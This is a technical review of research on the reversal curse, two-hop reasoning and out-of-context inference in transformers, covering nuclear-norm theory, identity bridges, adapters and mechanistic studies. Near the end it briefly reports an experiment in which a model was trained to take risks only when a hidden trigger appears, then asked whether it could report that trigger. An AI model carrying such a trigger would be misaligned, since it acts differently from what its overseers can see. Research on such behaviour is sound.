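Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the first failure in *The Reversal Curse*. Two of them had noticed it while working on their earlier paper *Taken out of context*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's group fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, each with the name and description in a fixed order. When prompted with the second half of a sentence, the models were no more likely to produce the first half than random words.

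Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare even in a collection that large. They address it by training on every text a second time with the word order reversed but names kept intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the curse partly to next-token prediction. On one reversal task, Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, scored 0 percent, while GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 percent.

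Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the failure mathematically in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. Their one-layer transformer has a merged output-value matrix, and the last token of a prompt does not attend to itself. For the two-token prompt "Alice", "husband", all the attention therefore goes to Alice, and Bob's score is the matrix entry in Bob's row and Alice's column. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises that entry. The reversed question depends on a separate entry, in Alice's row and Bob's column.

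Their training data also included other couples in both directions, so the model could in principle have learned that "husband" and "wife" are inverses, but this made no difference. They prove that the probability of every training answer approaches 1, while the probability of a reversed answer missing from the data never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size.

One-hot vectors might seem to cause this, since they rule out any overlap between Alice and Bob. In a simpler model, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with random vectors that are only nearly perpendicular. If L is the training loss and L_rev the loss on the reversed question, then at every time t

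L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where ε can be as small as we like if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, a millionfold drop in the training loss guarantees that the reversed question keeps at least 87 percent of its original loss.

They also trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 200 pairs of symbols, 140 in both directions and 60 in only one. The model learned its training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing directions.

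### Two matrices don't help by themselves

Training the output and value matrices separately was enough to fill in the missing block in the task about cities and languages, but it isn't enough to infer reversed facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma, Huang, Zhu and Sojoudi, proves that if the factorized model is trained only on forward facts ("Alice's husband is Bob"), Alice's margin over every other woman as Bob's wife is exactly zero in the solution of the nuclear-norm problem.

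The reversed inference fails because Bob never appears in a training prompt. The factorized model has two lists of numbers for him, one in the output matrix for his role as an answer and one in the value matrix for his role in prompts. Training on forward facts changes only the first. The gradient for the second is zero throughout training, so it keeps its small random starting values while the other weights grow. Raul's name, by contrast, appeared in the prompt of one training statement.

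Minimizing the nuclear norm gives the same result. Any nonzero entry in Bob's column would increase the norm without helping to satisfy any constraint, so the column is zero in every solution. Ma and colleagues assume for this theorem that the problem has only one solution, but this argument holds without that assumption.

### Sentences that say nothing new

An identity bridge is a training example that maps an entity to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". It puts Bob in a prompt without giving any information about who is married to whom. Ma and colleagues add one for every person and prove that the reversal margin becomes positive, which means that for each husband, the model ranks his wife above every other answer.

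The effect is easiest to see in blocks. Leaving out the relations, the output-value matrix has four, depending on whether wives or husbands are in the prompt and whether wives or husbands are the answer:

| | Wives in the prompt | Husbands in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wives as answers | identity bridges | **missing** |
| Husbands as answers | forward facts | identity bridges |

As before, we describe each block by one number, the lead of the right person over the others in the same block. Forward facts alone require a lead of 1 in the bottom-left block and nothing elsewhere. If the missing block has a lead of x, the 2×2 matrix of these four numbers has nuclear norm 1 + x, which is smallest when x is zero.

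The identity bridges require a lead of 1 in both diagonal blocks. Three of the four numbers are then 1 and the fourth is x, as with Alice's and Raul's cities and languages, so the nuclear norm is again smallest when x is also 1. With the bridges, one pattern per couple can cover all four blocks, while leaving a block blank requires two patterns per couple.

The full problem doesn't fill the block completely, because the bridges also work against it. "The name of Bob is Bob" requires Bob to beat Alice by at least 1, and that becomes harder as Alice's entry in Bob's column rises. For ten couples, the number in Ma and colleagues' one-layer experiment, the smallest nuclear norm occurs at x ≈ 0.44. The solution is:

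| | Alice | Bob | husband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.40 | **0.15** | −1 |
| Any other wife | 0.40 | **−0.29** | −1 |
| Bob | 0.40 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Any other husband | −0.60 | 0.15 | 1 |

To score "Alice's husband", we add the first and third columns, and Bob scores highest with 1.40. For "the name of Bob", we use Bob's column alone. For "Bob's wife", we subtract the "husband" column from Bob's, which gives Alice 1.15, every other wife 0.71 and Bob 0.15. So the model answers the reversed question correctly, with a margin slightly under half its margin on the training data.

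In the experiment, gradient descent produced weights with this block structure. The model trained with bridges answered all ten reversed questions correctly, while the one trained only on forward facts stayed at its starting level.

This doesn't contradict the negative result of Zhu and colleagues. Training their merged matrix doesn't favor sharing patterns between blocks. Their one-layer model also couldn't have learned the bridges alongside the facts, because its prediction depends only on the person in the prompt. It would give the same answer to "Alice's husband" and "the name of Alice".

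### The same task in disguise

Ma and colleagues show that reversal with identity bridges is a fact-and-implication task in different words. With attention fixed, the model uses only the sum of the vectors for the person and the relation, so it can't distinguish two prompts with the same sum. Write a for Alice's vector and r₊, r₋ and r_id for "husband", "wife" and "name". If r_id lies halfway between the other two, r_id = (r₊ + r₋)/2, we can define a new subject

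s = a + (r₊ − r₋)/2,

and then

a + r₊ = s + r_id and a + r_id = s + r₋.

The first equation turns "Alice, husband" into "s, name", and the second turns "Alice, name" into "s, wife". In English, s is "Alice's husband", and the four kinds of statement translate as follows:

| Reversal task | Fact-and-implication task |
|---|---|
| Alice's husband is Bob | Alice's husband is named Bob (fact) |
| The name of Alice is Alice | Alice's husband has the wife Alice (implication) |
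| The name of Bob is Bob | Bob is named Bob (fact) |
| Test: Bob's wife is Alice | Test: Bob has the wife Alice (implication) |

"Alice's husband" is the training subject and "Bob" is the test subject. They share a fact, their name, so the model gives them the same implication. Here the inference is logically valid because both subjects are the same man.

The earlier formula for the margin does not hold under this translation. With one training subject for every test subject, it would give a margin of 1 instead of 0.44. The formula assumes that every subject and relation has its own one-hot vector, but here all the training subjects share the "husband" vector and "name" is the zero vector.

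### Where the assumptions matter

For the theorem about identity bridges, Ma and colleagues choose the relation vectors by hand, making "wife" the exact negative of "husband" and "name" the zero vector. They justify the first choice by a well-known regularity in learned word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", and present that choice as a stand-in for what a model would learn in pretraining.

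The result depends heavily on that choice, because the word "wife" never appears in the training data and gets its meaning entirely from the minus sign. If "wife" had its own one-hot vector instead, training would be exactly the same, but the column for "wife" would stay empty, and the answer to "Bob's wife" would come from Bob's column alone. Alice's entry in that column would still be higher than the other women's, but Bob's is the highest of all, so the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

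The zero vector for "name" matters less. Relation columns can't distinguish one person from another, so they can't provide any of the leads that the three trained blocks require. If "name" had its own vector, the pull on the missing block would remain, but the exact translation into facts and implications would be lost.

Ma and colleagues also assume that the nuclear-norm problem with bridges has a single solution. Without this assumption, symmetry guarantees only an average lead across couples, as in Huang and colleagues' theorem. Like that theorem, the result describes the global minimum, which training may not reach.

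### A test on a model with a billion weights

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, on 100 randomly matched pairs of real first names. They ran one version with husbands and wives and another with parents and children, three times each. For every couple, the training data contained three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
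- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The test asked for the wife of Bob. Accuracy rose to nearly 50 percent in both versions, compared with 1 percent for a random guess among the 100 wives. The control model trained only on sentences of the form "The husband of Alice is Bob". It fitted them perfectly, but its accuracy on the reversed questions stayed around zero.

The second sentence in the list is the translated form of "The name of Alice is Alice". The translation was essential. When the researchers used the plain form, the model never learned the reversal, and by the end of training it answered about 60 percent of the questions with the husband's own name, as in "The wife of Bob is Bob". Ma and colleagues call this a copying shortcut. We should also expect this answer from the theory if "wife" isn't the exact opposite of "husband" inside the real model.

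Unlike both failed versions, the successful data also contain the word "wife", always followed by the name of a woman in the test. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" doesn't reveal whom Alice married, so Ma and colleagues can fairly say that they never trained on a reversed fact. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the bridge from the effect of teaching the model which names can follow "wife". Guessing among those names can't explain the 50 percent result, though, so the model must have linked particular husbands to particular wives.

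The result is also fragile:

| Condition | Accuracy on reversed questions |
|---|---|
| Names of one token (numbers such as "34") | nearly 100% |
| Names of two tokens ("Sophia") | about 50% |
| Names of three tokens ("Catalina") | about 10% |
| Weight decay 0.15 | 12% |
| Weight decay 0.30 | 55% |
| Weight decay 0.45 | 33% |

The method works almost perfectly on one-token names, which come closest to the symbolic task. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, also favours a small nuclear norm when a model trains two factors, so its benefit at moderate strength fits the theory. But because weight decay helps, the 50 percent result isn't due to the implicit bias of gradient descent alone. The main runs used whichever learning rate and weight decay worked best, and the six copies of each forward fact also helped considerably.

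### Two steps in one layer

Identity bridges come from work on two-hop reasoning, where the model has to combine two facts that share an entity. Zhu and colleagues had shown that their merged model can't do this. After training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", it gives C a probability of at most 1/M when the prompt asks directly where A leads in the end. They argue that a written chain of thought helps because the model can write down B first, which makes both steps questions from its training data.

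Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) introduced the bridge in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They first tested a GPT-2 model trained on the two hops separately. They took its internal state after a prompt like "Alice's mother" and inserted it in place of "Carol" in the prompt "Carol works in". The model could not produce the answer, "Rome". It had learned one representation of Carol as an answer and another as part of a prompt, but nothing in the training data required the two to match.

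For their theory they use what they call the Emb-MLP model. Each token in the prompt has a list of numbers, the model adds the lists up, and a second matrix turns the total into scores. This is a factorized lookup table with equal attention on every token, so the argument about the nuclear norm applies directly. The relevant blocks are:

| | Alice in the prompt | Carol in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
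| Carol as the answer | first hop | identity bridge |
| Rome as the answer | **missing** | second hop |

With the bridge, three of the four leads are again 1 and the fourth is missing. Without it, only two opposite corners have to be 1. If the other two are x for the missing block and y for the bridge, the squared nuclear norm is 4 + (x − y)² as long as xy is at most 1. This is smallest whenever x and y are equal, so setting both to 0 gives the same norm as setting both to 1. The tie is broken in favour of 0 because "Alice's mother" must also score Carol above Rome and every other workplace, and the norm needed for this is smallest when x is 0.

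The four cases compare as follows, with the other untrained blocks left at zero:

| Training data | Nuclear norm, gap blank | Nuclear norm, gap filled |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal, forward facts only | 1 | 2 |
| Reversal with identity bridges | 2.24 | 2 |
| Two hops, no bridge | 2 | 2.24 |
| Two hops with identity bridge | 2.24 | 2 |

The preference for a small nuclear norm therefore fills a gap only when the trained blocks in the same row and the same column already share a pattern that can extend to it. This doesn't depend on whether the conclusion follows logically, so a model can infer Java for Raul from a coincidence and still fail to infer Bob's wife from his marriage.

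Lin and colleagues prove that the composed question has a positive margin with the bridge when the number of entities is large, and a negative margin without the bridge. Both theorems rely on the regularity condition from Huang and colleagues' proof. The proof for the case without a bridge omits the constraint that Carol must also score higher than other people's workplaces, but restoring it doesn't change the conclusion.

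### When one subject has many answers

The theorems cover only the simplest data, with one relation for each hop. Lin and colleagues measure the complexity of harder data by C, the number of first-hop relations. With C = 3, for example, the data might include Alice's mother, doctor and landlord, and the model would have to predict where each of them works.

At C = 1, every model trained with the bridge answered almost all two-hop questions correctly. These models included Emb-MLP, a standard GPT-2, and 12-layer models in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. As C rose to 9, accuracy fell in all of them, and GPT-2's accuracy declined much as Emb-MLP's did.

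The lookup table largely explains the fall for Emb-MLP, because none of its entries depends on both the person and the relation. Alice's column has to hold the workplaces of her mother, doctor and landlord together. The column for "mother" could pick out the right one only by adding to its score, but it adds the same amount to that workplace's score whoever the person is, and other people's mothers work elsewhere. A deep transformer doesn't have this limitation, so the similar decline in GPT-2 suggests that GPT-2 too had mostly stored direct links from subjects to answers.

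Starting GPT-2 from smaller random weights than usual made the decline less steep, and stronger weight decay also helped at high complexity. In those runs, the internal state after "Alice's mother" moved closer to the state for "Carol" from layer to layer, which didn't happen with standard settings. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had begun to use the intermediate entity instead of the shortcut.

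Two further experiments show that the repair is local. When the researchers kept correct bridges for only some entities, accuracy closely followed the share they kept, so the model hadn't learned a general rule that an entity is itself. For chains of three facts, training Emb-MLP on single facts and bridges was not enough. It also needed training on two-hop questions, which filled in the blocks next to the missing one.

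### Bridges as a condition for two-hop reasoning

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, reach a similar result by analyzing the course of training instead of its limit. They treat two-hop reasoning as a kind of analogy. If A and A′ both lead to B, and A′ also leads to C, then by analogy A leads to C. Setting A′ equal to B turns these premises into the two hops, "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and an identity bridge, "B leads to B".

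Their model has trainable attention, a value matrix and a further linear layer. They train the attention and value matrices first, then the linear layer. For data with N chains of facts, they prove that, with high probability, training with bridges brings the error on two-hop questions to zero, and they give an explicit bound on the number of steps. Without bridges, the error stays at 1 − 1/N, the same as guessing. The difference comes from whether the value matrix gives A and B similar vectors.

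The positive theorem requires long random vectors, small starting weights, small steps and several copies of each first-hop fact and bridge. When Xu and colleagues trained all layers of a GPT-2 model together, as is usual, it answered 99.7 percent of the two-hop questions with bridges and none of those without.

They describe bridges as necessary in their setting. The theorem shows that the two hops alone aren't enough, but it doesn't rule out that other additions to the data, such as some worked two-hop examples, could replace the bridges.

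Their test question is also easier than it sounds, because it contains the subject and the second relation but leaves out the first. In the running example, the prompt would be "Alice works in" and the correct answer would be Rome. In ordinary English that statement is false, since it is Alice's mother who works in Rome. The Emb-MLP model at C = 1 would also favour Rome over other workplaces for this prompt, because that preference is stored in Alice's column and doesn't depend on the word "mother". The link that lets a one-layer model answer the two-hop question correctly therefore also makes it attribute the mother's workplace to Alice.

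## What carries over from one layer to large language models

The theorem about test questions describes a model with one attention layer and unrelated tokens, trained indefinitely with plain gradient descent. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with many layers and pretrained token vectors, using an adaptive optimizer for only 100 updates. Most of these models still linked invented people to arbitrary attributes. To find out whether the theorem explains this, we have to check how much of its argument still holds without each simplification.

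### Tokens that already resemble each other

One-hot vectors make all tokens equally unrelated, which removes everything a pretrained model knows about which words go together. Suppose instead that each token has a fixed vector, x for a token in the prompt and u for a token in the answer, and that a merged matrix M gives answer a the score u_a · M x_s for subject s. Leaving aside the corrections for wrong answers, a gradient step on "Raul lives in Paris" adds a multiple of u_Paris x_Raulᵀ to M. The score of any answer a for any subject s then rises in proportion to

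(u_a · u_Paris)(x_s · x_Raul).

With one-hot vectors this is zero unless a is Paris and s is Raul. But if French has an overlap of 0.3 with Paris after pretraining and German only 0.1, the step helps French more than German. A merged matrix can then infer Raul's language without any training subject. This may be why Peng and colleagues' model, which kept its pretrained vectors, did much better with true pairs of cities and countries than with switched ones. The same overlap does not help with Brazil and Assembly.

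Subjects can also resemble each other. In the emblem task of *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Munich never appears in the fine-tuning data, so the toy model would have nothing in Munich's column. A pretrained model can still choose the right emblem if its internal states for Paris and Munich already share whatever marks a place as European. To measure this, the researchers reduced the pretrained model's state for each place to 16 numbers and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the continent from them. They did the same for 69 other relations.

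The probe's accuracy on a relation predicted how well the fine-tuned model generalized, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The probe also predicted some mistakes. Its three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5 percent of the wrong labels, compared with 8.8 percent after the researchers shuffled the wrong labels among subjects. These results are correlational because the researchers didn't alter the models' representations to test their effect. They suggest that much of what a large model infers depends on similarities that existed before fine-tuning, which the toy model excludes.

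Large models also train their token vectors, which makes the difference between merged and factorized models less clear. Multiplying a merged matrix by a trained table of token vectors gives a product of two trained matrices, as in the factorized model. The Emb-MLP model of Lin and colleagues has this form, and it fills in missing blocks. So the merged model fails only if its token vectors are fixed.

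If the output matrix, the value matrix and the token vectors all change during training, the model multiplies three trained matrices. The cheapest way to split a number σ into three factors is to make each the cube root of σ, which costs 3σ^(2/3). The same holds for each singular value of a matrix, so training would now favour a small sum of σᵢ^(2/3) instead of a small sum of σᵢ. This can be applied to the earlier example with four test subjects for every training subject, where x is the strength of the missing implication:

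| x | Two factors: sum of σᵢ | Three factors: sum of σᵢ^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 2.65 |
| ½ | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 2.15 |

With two factors the best value of x is ½, and with three it is 1. A third factor increases the penalty for a second pattern, so the model fills the gap completely at this ratio. A weak implication has the lower penalty again only at much more lopsided ratios, such as one training subject to 100 test subjects. The example fixes the trained leads at exactly 1, so it is only a rough guide to the full problem. But it suggests that the square-root rule for the margin applies only to models with exactly two trained factors, while the tendency to fill the gap is more general.

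### Optimizers, weight decay and the length of training

Adam, the optimizer that AdamW builds on, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large ones. The theorems on margins assume plain gradient descent, so they don't cover this rescaling.

The optimizer makes little difference for the merged model. If the French and German entries under Raul start equal, they get equal gradients, so they stay equal under Adam too.

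The factorized model is less predictable. Rotating all its lists of numbers together leaves the sum of squares unchanged, but Adam treats each position in a list separately, so it may favour a different kind of solution. Because Adam moves all weights at similar speeds, it could plausibly favour solutions whose largest single weight is small. If each list has k numbers, none larger than c in absolute value, the dot product of two lists is at most kc², and it reaches this limit only if the lists are identical. In the small example with Alice and Raul, getting all three trained leads to 1 with the smallest possible c makes every list the same, which sets Raul's missing lead to 1 as well. The number of test subjects doesn't change this result.

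This sketch covers only one small matrix and one assumed bias, but it again fills the gap while breaking the square-root rule. The main one-layer run used AdamW, so it could help settle the matter. The nuclear-norm solution would make the test subjects' language entries 0.58 times as strong as the training subjects', but Huang and colleagues don't compare the two strengths.

Weight decay also complicates the explanation, because it can produce the same preference directly. Suppose training adds a penalty of (λ/2)(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²) to the loss. By the identity that connects the two norms, the smallest penalty over all factorizations of a table W is λ‖W‖\*. For the merged model, the penalty is (λ/2)‖W‖_F². Decay therefore favours filling the gap in the factorized model and leaving it blank in the merged model, and this happens at finite weights, without endless training. AdamW applies decay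 separately from its adaptive steps, so the equivalence is only approximate there.

Huang and colleagues don't report how much weight decay they used. A value of 0.01, a common default, would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by about 10 percent over 20,000 steps at their learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is probably too little to explain the result. A value of 0.1, which Lin and colleagues used for their 12-layer models, would shrink it by 63 percent. Running the toy experiment without weight decay would distinguish between the two explanations.

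Weight decay of either strength would have been negligible in the fine-tuning runs because training was short. Every update used the whole dataset, so 100 passes through the data meant 100 updates. Adam typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update. Over the whole run, a weight could therefore change by about 0.03 at the highest learning rate the researchers tried and 0.0001 at the lowest. For comparison, the starting weights of a standard GPT-2 model have a standard deviation of 0.02.

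After such short training, the models probably didn't come near the limit that the theorem describes. They may have stayed so close to their pretrained weights that the overlaps between their internal lists hardly changed. If so, each correction would have spread only through existing resemblances, as in the formula for fixed token vectors. The models then couldn't have learned that Brazilians code in Assembly, because pretraining gives an invented person from Brazil no special resemblance to other invented people from Brazil.

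Since the models learned most of the fictitious links, fine-tuning must have changed how they represent the names, even in 100 updates. The factorized toy model also aligns the lists of people from the same city. But a short training run can produce this alignment without approaching the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove for a finite number of training steps requires several copies of the shared facts. One copy was enough in their experiments, but to explain that case they too rely on the theory of margins in the limit of infinite training.

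### Low-rank adapters

Many researchers fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep a pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

An adapter is thus a factorized model of the change to W₀. The argument about nuclear norms should apply to BA even where W₀ is a single merged matrix, so a model might infer implications after adapter training that it would miss after full training of the same matrix. The limit on rank also favors shared patterns, but it would have little effect in the five-model experiment because five fact-implication pairs need far fewer than 64 patterns.

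The available comparisons don't test this prediction. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that models pretrained on invented biographies memorized them almost perfectly but, after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, could answer almost no questions about the other half. Full fine-tuning and adapters both failed unless the pretraining data presented the same knowledge in varied forms. The questions asked for facts stated in the biographies, so they tested retrieval rather than inference.

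In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared adapters in every layer of the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 with an adapter in a single layer. They trained the model on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless codename, then asked it to describe the function. It almost never succeeded with adapters in all layers but often did with an adapter in one suitable layer, probably because it had less room to overfit. If so, limited capacity can help a large model generalize, whereas the factorized model in the toy experiment generalized even though it had more capacity than it needed.

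### Many layers and stored facts

In a one-layer model without MLPs, the score for French after "Raul speaks" has to be a sum of one entry for Raul and one for "speaks". An MLP can respond to the combination of Raul and "lives in", so it could store his city without affecting any other question about him. Adding an MLP therefore also makes plain memorization easier. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* analyses a model with an MLP, which stores features that combine a subject, a relation and an answer, while attention learns to suppress irrelevant context.

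Large transformers also have normalization steps that rescale internal states to a standard size. The theory of margins requires a fixed relation between the size of the weights and the size of the scores, and these steps break it.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, looked for the parts of pretrained models that turn a new fact into the answer to a different question. They fine-tuned a model on statements like "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then tested whether it knew what language people in John Doe's city speak. The link from Tokyo to Japanese came from pretraining. In a second dataset, the new fact supplied the second step of the reasoning rather than the first. The model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

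They defined a component as one attention head or one MLP, at a particular layer and token position. They then compared the original model with the fine-tuned one, using a reward such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and looked for three roles:

- Informative components store the new fact. To find them, the researchers give a single component its fine-tuned weights, leave the rest of the original model alone, and measure how much the reward rises.
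- Downstream components turn the stored fact into the answer. Here the component keeps its original weights but receives the input it would get if all earlier layers had their fine-tuned weights. Only its new output goes into the original model.
- Upstream components prepare the request for the fact. The researchers replace a component's output with a constant and measure how much the reward falls. The score is the extra damage this does when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights.

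In practice, they estimated these effects with a linear approximation.

In OLMo-7B, the new fact about where John Doe lives was mainly in early and middle MLPs, at the tokens of his name. Late MLPs and attention heads at the last token of the prompt then supplied the language spoken there. In the temple dataset, early and middle MLPs at the temple's name were upstream of late MLPs at the last token, which held the new fact about the mayor. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the two facts one after the other.

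Fine-tuning only some of the layers supported this conclusion. When only the early layers were trainable, the model generalized on the language questions but not on the temple questions, and training only the late layers had the reverse effect. Sequential recall would produce this pattern. If the model stores John Doe's city in a late layer, it retrieves the city too late to look up the city's language.

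*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which moves selected fine-tuned weights into the original model, also finds that fine-tuned facts enter the computation in more than one place. One route adds the fact while the model processes the name, and another recalls it at the last token. Either route is enough in some cases, but others require both.

Sequential recall differs from the toy model's shortcut, which never uses Paris as an intermediate step. Feng and colleagues' test is also a different task, because the model already had the link between city and language, whereas the link between Brazil and Assembly had to come from fine-tuning.

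Their account of pretraining suggests how a deep model might learn such a link. Suppose the model has already learned that Daniel Gray comes from Brazil when it trains on "Daniel Gray codes in Assembly". Its early layers may then retrieve Brazil whenever they process his name, and training can improve the prediction by strengthening a route from Brazil to Assembly in later layers. That route would also apply to everyone else from Brazil. If the model learns that he codes in Assembly before it learns where he comes from, it has no country to retrieve and must store the language as an isolated fact about him.

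Feng and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models could draw the inferences when facts came before their implications or together with them, but failed when all the implications came first. The researchers also isolated the newly learned route as a difference between sets of weights. When they added this difference to another copy of the model, that copy drew counterfactual conclusions.

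The nuclear-norm theorem treats all training statements as one dataset, so it can't predict an effect of their order. Huang and colleagues included every statement in every update, which is consistent with both explanations.

### Fine-tuning that adds one vector

Wang and colleagues found a simpler change in several other tasks called out-of-context reasoning. In one of these tasks, a model trained on risky choices later describes itself as risk-seeking. For this task, they put a rank-64 adapter in one layer of Gemma 3 and recorded what it added to the model's internal state at 40 tokens, 20 from the training data and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

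The adapter could have added vectors in up to 64 independent directions, but nearly all the vectors it added lay along a single line. When the researchers replaced the adapter with a constant vector in that direction, the model still generalized, though less reliably. A single vector trained from scratch worked as well as the adapters or better. For the model that had learned to be cautious, the tokens closest to the adapter's direction included "lowering", "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

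Wang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already represents the concept of risk and uses it in many situations. Fine-tuning only has to push the internal state towards that concept. More than one push can work, at least in the function task, where repeated training runs gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions.

A constant vector can't explain the inference about Raul, because it shifts every prompt in the same way. It could make Java more likely for everyone, but it couldn't make the model answer Java for Raul and Python for Omar. An entry in a relation column of the toy model has the same limitation. For the tasks with codenames, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the codename's tokens. If "City 12345" stands for Tokyo, the vector makes the model treat the codename as Tokyo, and the model then uses what it learned about Tokyo in pretraining. The vector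 resembles a subject's column in the lookup table, except that the rest of the network processes it.

The three accounts therefore suit different tasks:

| What the model has to infer | Account that fits best |
|---|---|
| A tendency that runs through all the training data, such as taking risks | One constant vector |
| The identity behind a codename, and facts about it | A vector added at the codename's tokens |
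| A consequence of a new fact and a fact from pretraining | Recall in two steps |
| A new link between two attributes, such as country and programming language | A shared pattern, or a newly learned second step |

One task does not fit well in any of these rows. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then asked the model whether it had such a trigger. They were surprised that a vector at one fixed position was enough to produce this conditional behaviour. However, neither the vector nor the adapters enabled the model to report the trigger.

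### Geometric memory

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe geometric memory, a way of storing facts that might provide an alternative to the nuclear-norm explanation. They contrast it with associative memory, in which each entity has an arbitrary vector and a separate matrix records which entities occurred together. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain this information, and entities that are close in the network of facts get similar vectors even if no training example mentions them together.

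The main task uses a graph in which many long paths branch from one root. The model memorizes every edge as a separate fact and trains on complete paths from the root to some of the endpoints. It then has to produce the path to an endpoint it has seen only in single edges. If the model used associative memory, learning to chain the lookups should take time exponential in the length of the path. Yet transformers learned the task on very large graphs, while earlier models had failed on small graphs when the edges were in the prompt. For the large graphs, training each edge in both directions was important to avoid the reversal curse.

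The same idea would link Raul to French. If we draw each training statement as an edge, a path runs from Raul to Paris to Alice to French, but no such path connects him to German. The effect also appears in a small table with rows for Alice and Raul and columns for Paris and French, where every entry is 1 except Raul's entry for French, which is 0. The table's stronger pattern has a singular value of 1.62 and by itself gives Raul a value of 0.45 for French. A training process that favors the strongest patterns would therefore partly fill in Raul's missing link to French.

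Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the geometry to this kind of priority, which they call a spectral bias. They found the geometry in models with no limit on rank, even where it was no more compact than a plain list of edges. They argue that the usual pressures from architecture, optimization and training targets don't explain it. In a simple two-layer model, they trace the bias to how training with cross-entropy proceeds, but leave open why it appears in deep models.

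For the toy task, this explanation may be compatible with the nuclear norm and simply describe an earlier stage of training. The stronger patterns in a factorized model grow first, and the nuclear norm describes the proportions between patterns that training may eventually reach. The difference matters for large models because their fine-tuning stops early. So far, the evidence for reasoning with geometric memory comes only from symbolic tasks, so it doesn't show which process links Daniel Gray to Assembly.

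### What a lookup table can't answer

Recent large models can answer some two-step and even three-step questions from memory without writing out any steps, but a correct answer doesn't by itself rule out a lookup table. Suppose the question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Her column in the table could raise the scores of all answers connected with 1989, and the words for the prize could raise the scores of all literature laureates, so Camilo José Cela, who won in 1989, would get both increases.

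The table fails when one subject leads to several answers of the same type, as with the workplaces of Alice's mother, doctor and landlord. Taylor Swift's first album came out in 2006, when Orhan Pamuk won the prize, so her column would have to raise Pamuk's score too. The words "born" and "first album" couldn't then determine which laureate answers which question, and longer chains make this problem worse. To answer both questions correctly for many singers, a model must combine the person and the relation before it looks up the laureate.

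Arithmetic without written steps is even further from what the theory explains. The result of a long calculation may never have appeared in training, so the model can't retrieve it as a stored association.

### Three claims and how to test them

One claim is that even a very simple transformer can do out-of-context reasoning. One working example is enough to show this, and the one-layer experiment provides it. The theorem adds an explanation that depends on an unproved step, but the claim stands even if that explanation doesn't hold for large models.

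The claim that large models behave similarly is separate from the one-layer results. The five-model experiment supports it, although the results differed clearly between models and between links. Lin and colleagues found that two-step accuracy fell in both Emb-MLP and GPT-2 as the data became more complex, which also supports the claim. The similarity is limited, because pretrained models learn true links more easily than false ones and can generalize to subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

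The strongest claim is that large models reason out of context for the same reason as one-layer models. The most direct evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts from a collection of two-step questions. They then used prompts that left out the middle step, such as asking for a novel's city of birth without mentioning its author. When fine-tuning corrected a model's answer to the full question, it also made the right answer more likely after the shortened prompt. The increase was slight for questions the model still got wrong.

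They interpret this as a direct link from the novel to the city, like the one in Emb-MLP. But a model that silently recalls the author and then the author's birthplace could respond the same way, since a novel has no birthplace. Feng and colleagues' interventions favour two-step recall, at least when the model learned one of the facts in pretraining. The claim of a shared cause is still a hypothesis.

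The square-root rule offers one test. Researchers could fine-tune a model on several versions of the invented data, with different numbers of people per fact-implication pair. They would compare the lead of the right implication for test subjects with the smallest margin in the training data. For answers of one token, the difference between two log-probabilities is exactly the difference between their scores. The predictions are:

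| Training subjects per pair | Test subjects per pair | Relative lead, smallest nuclear norm | Relative lead, lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.5 | 1 |

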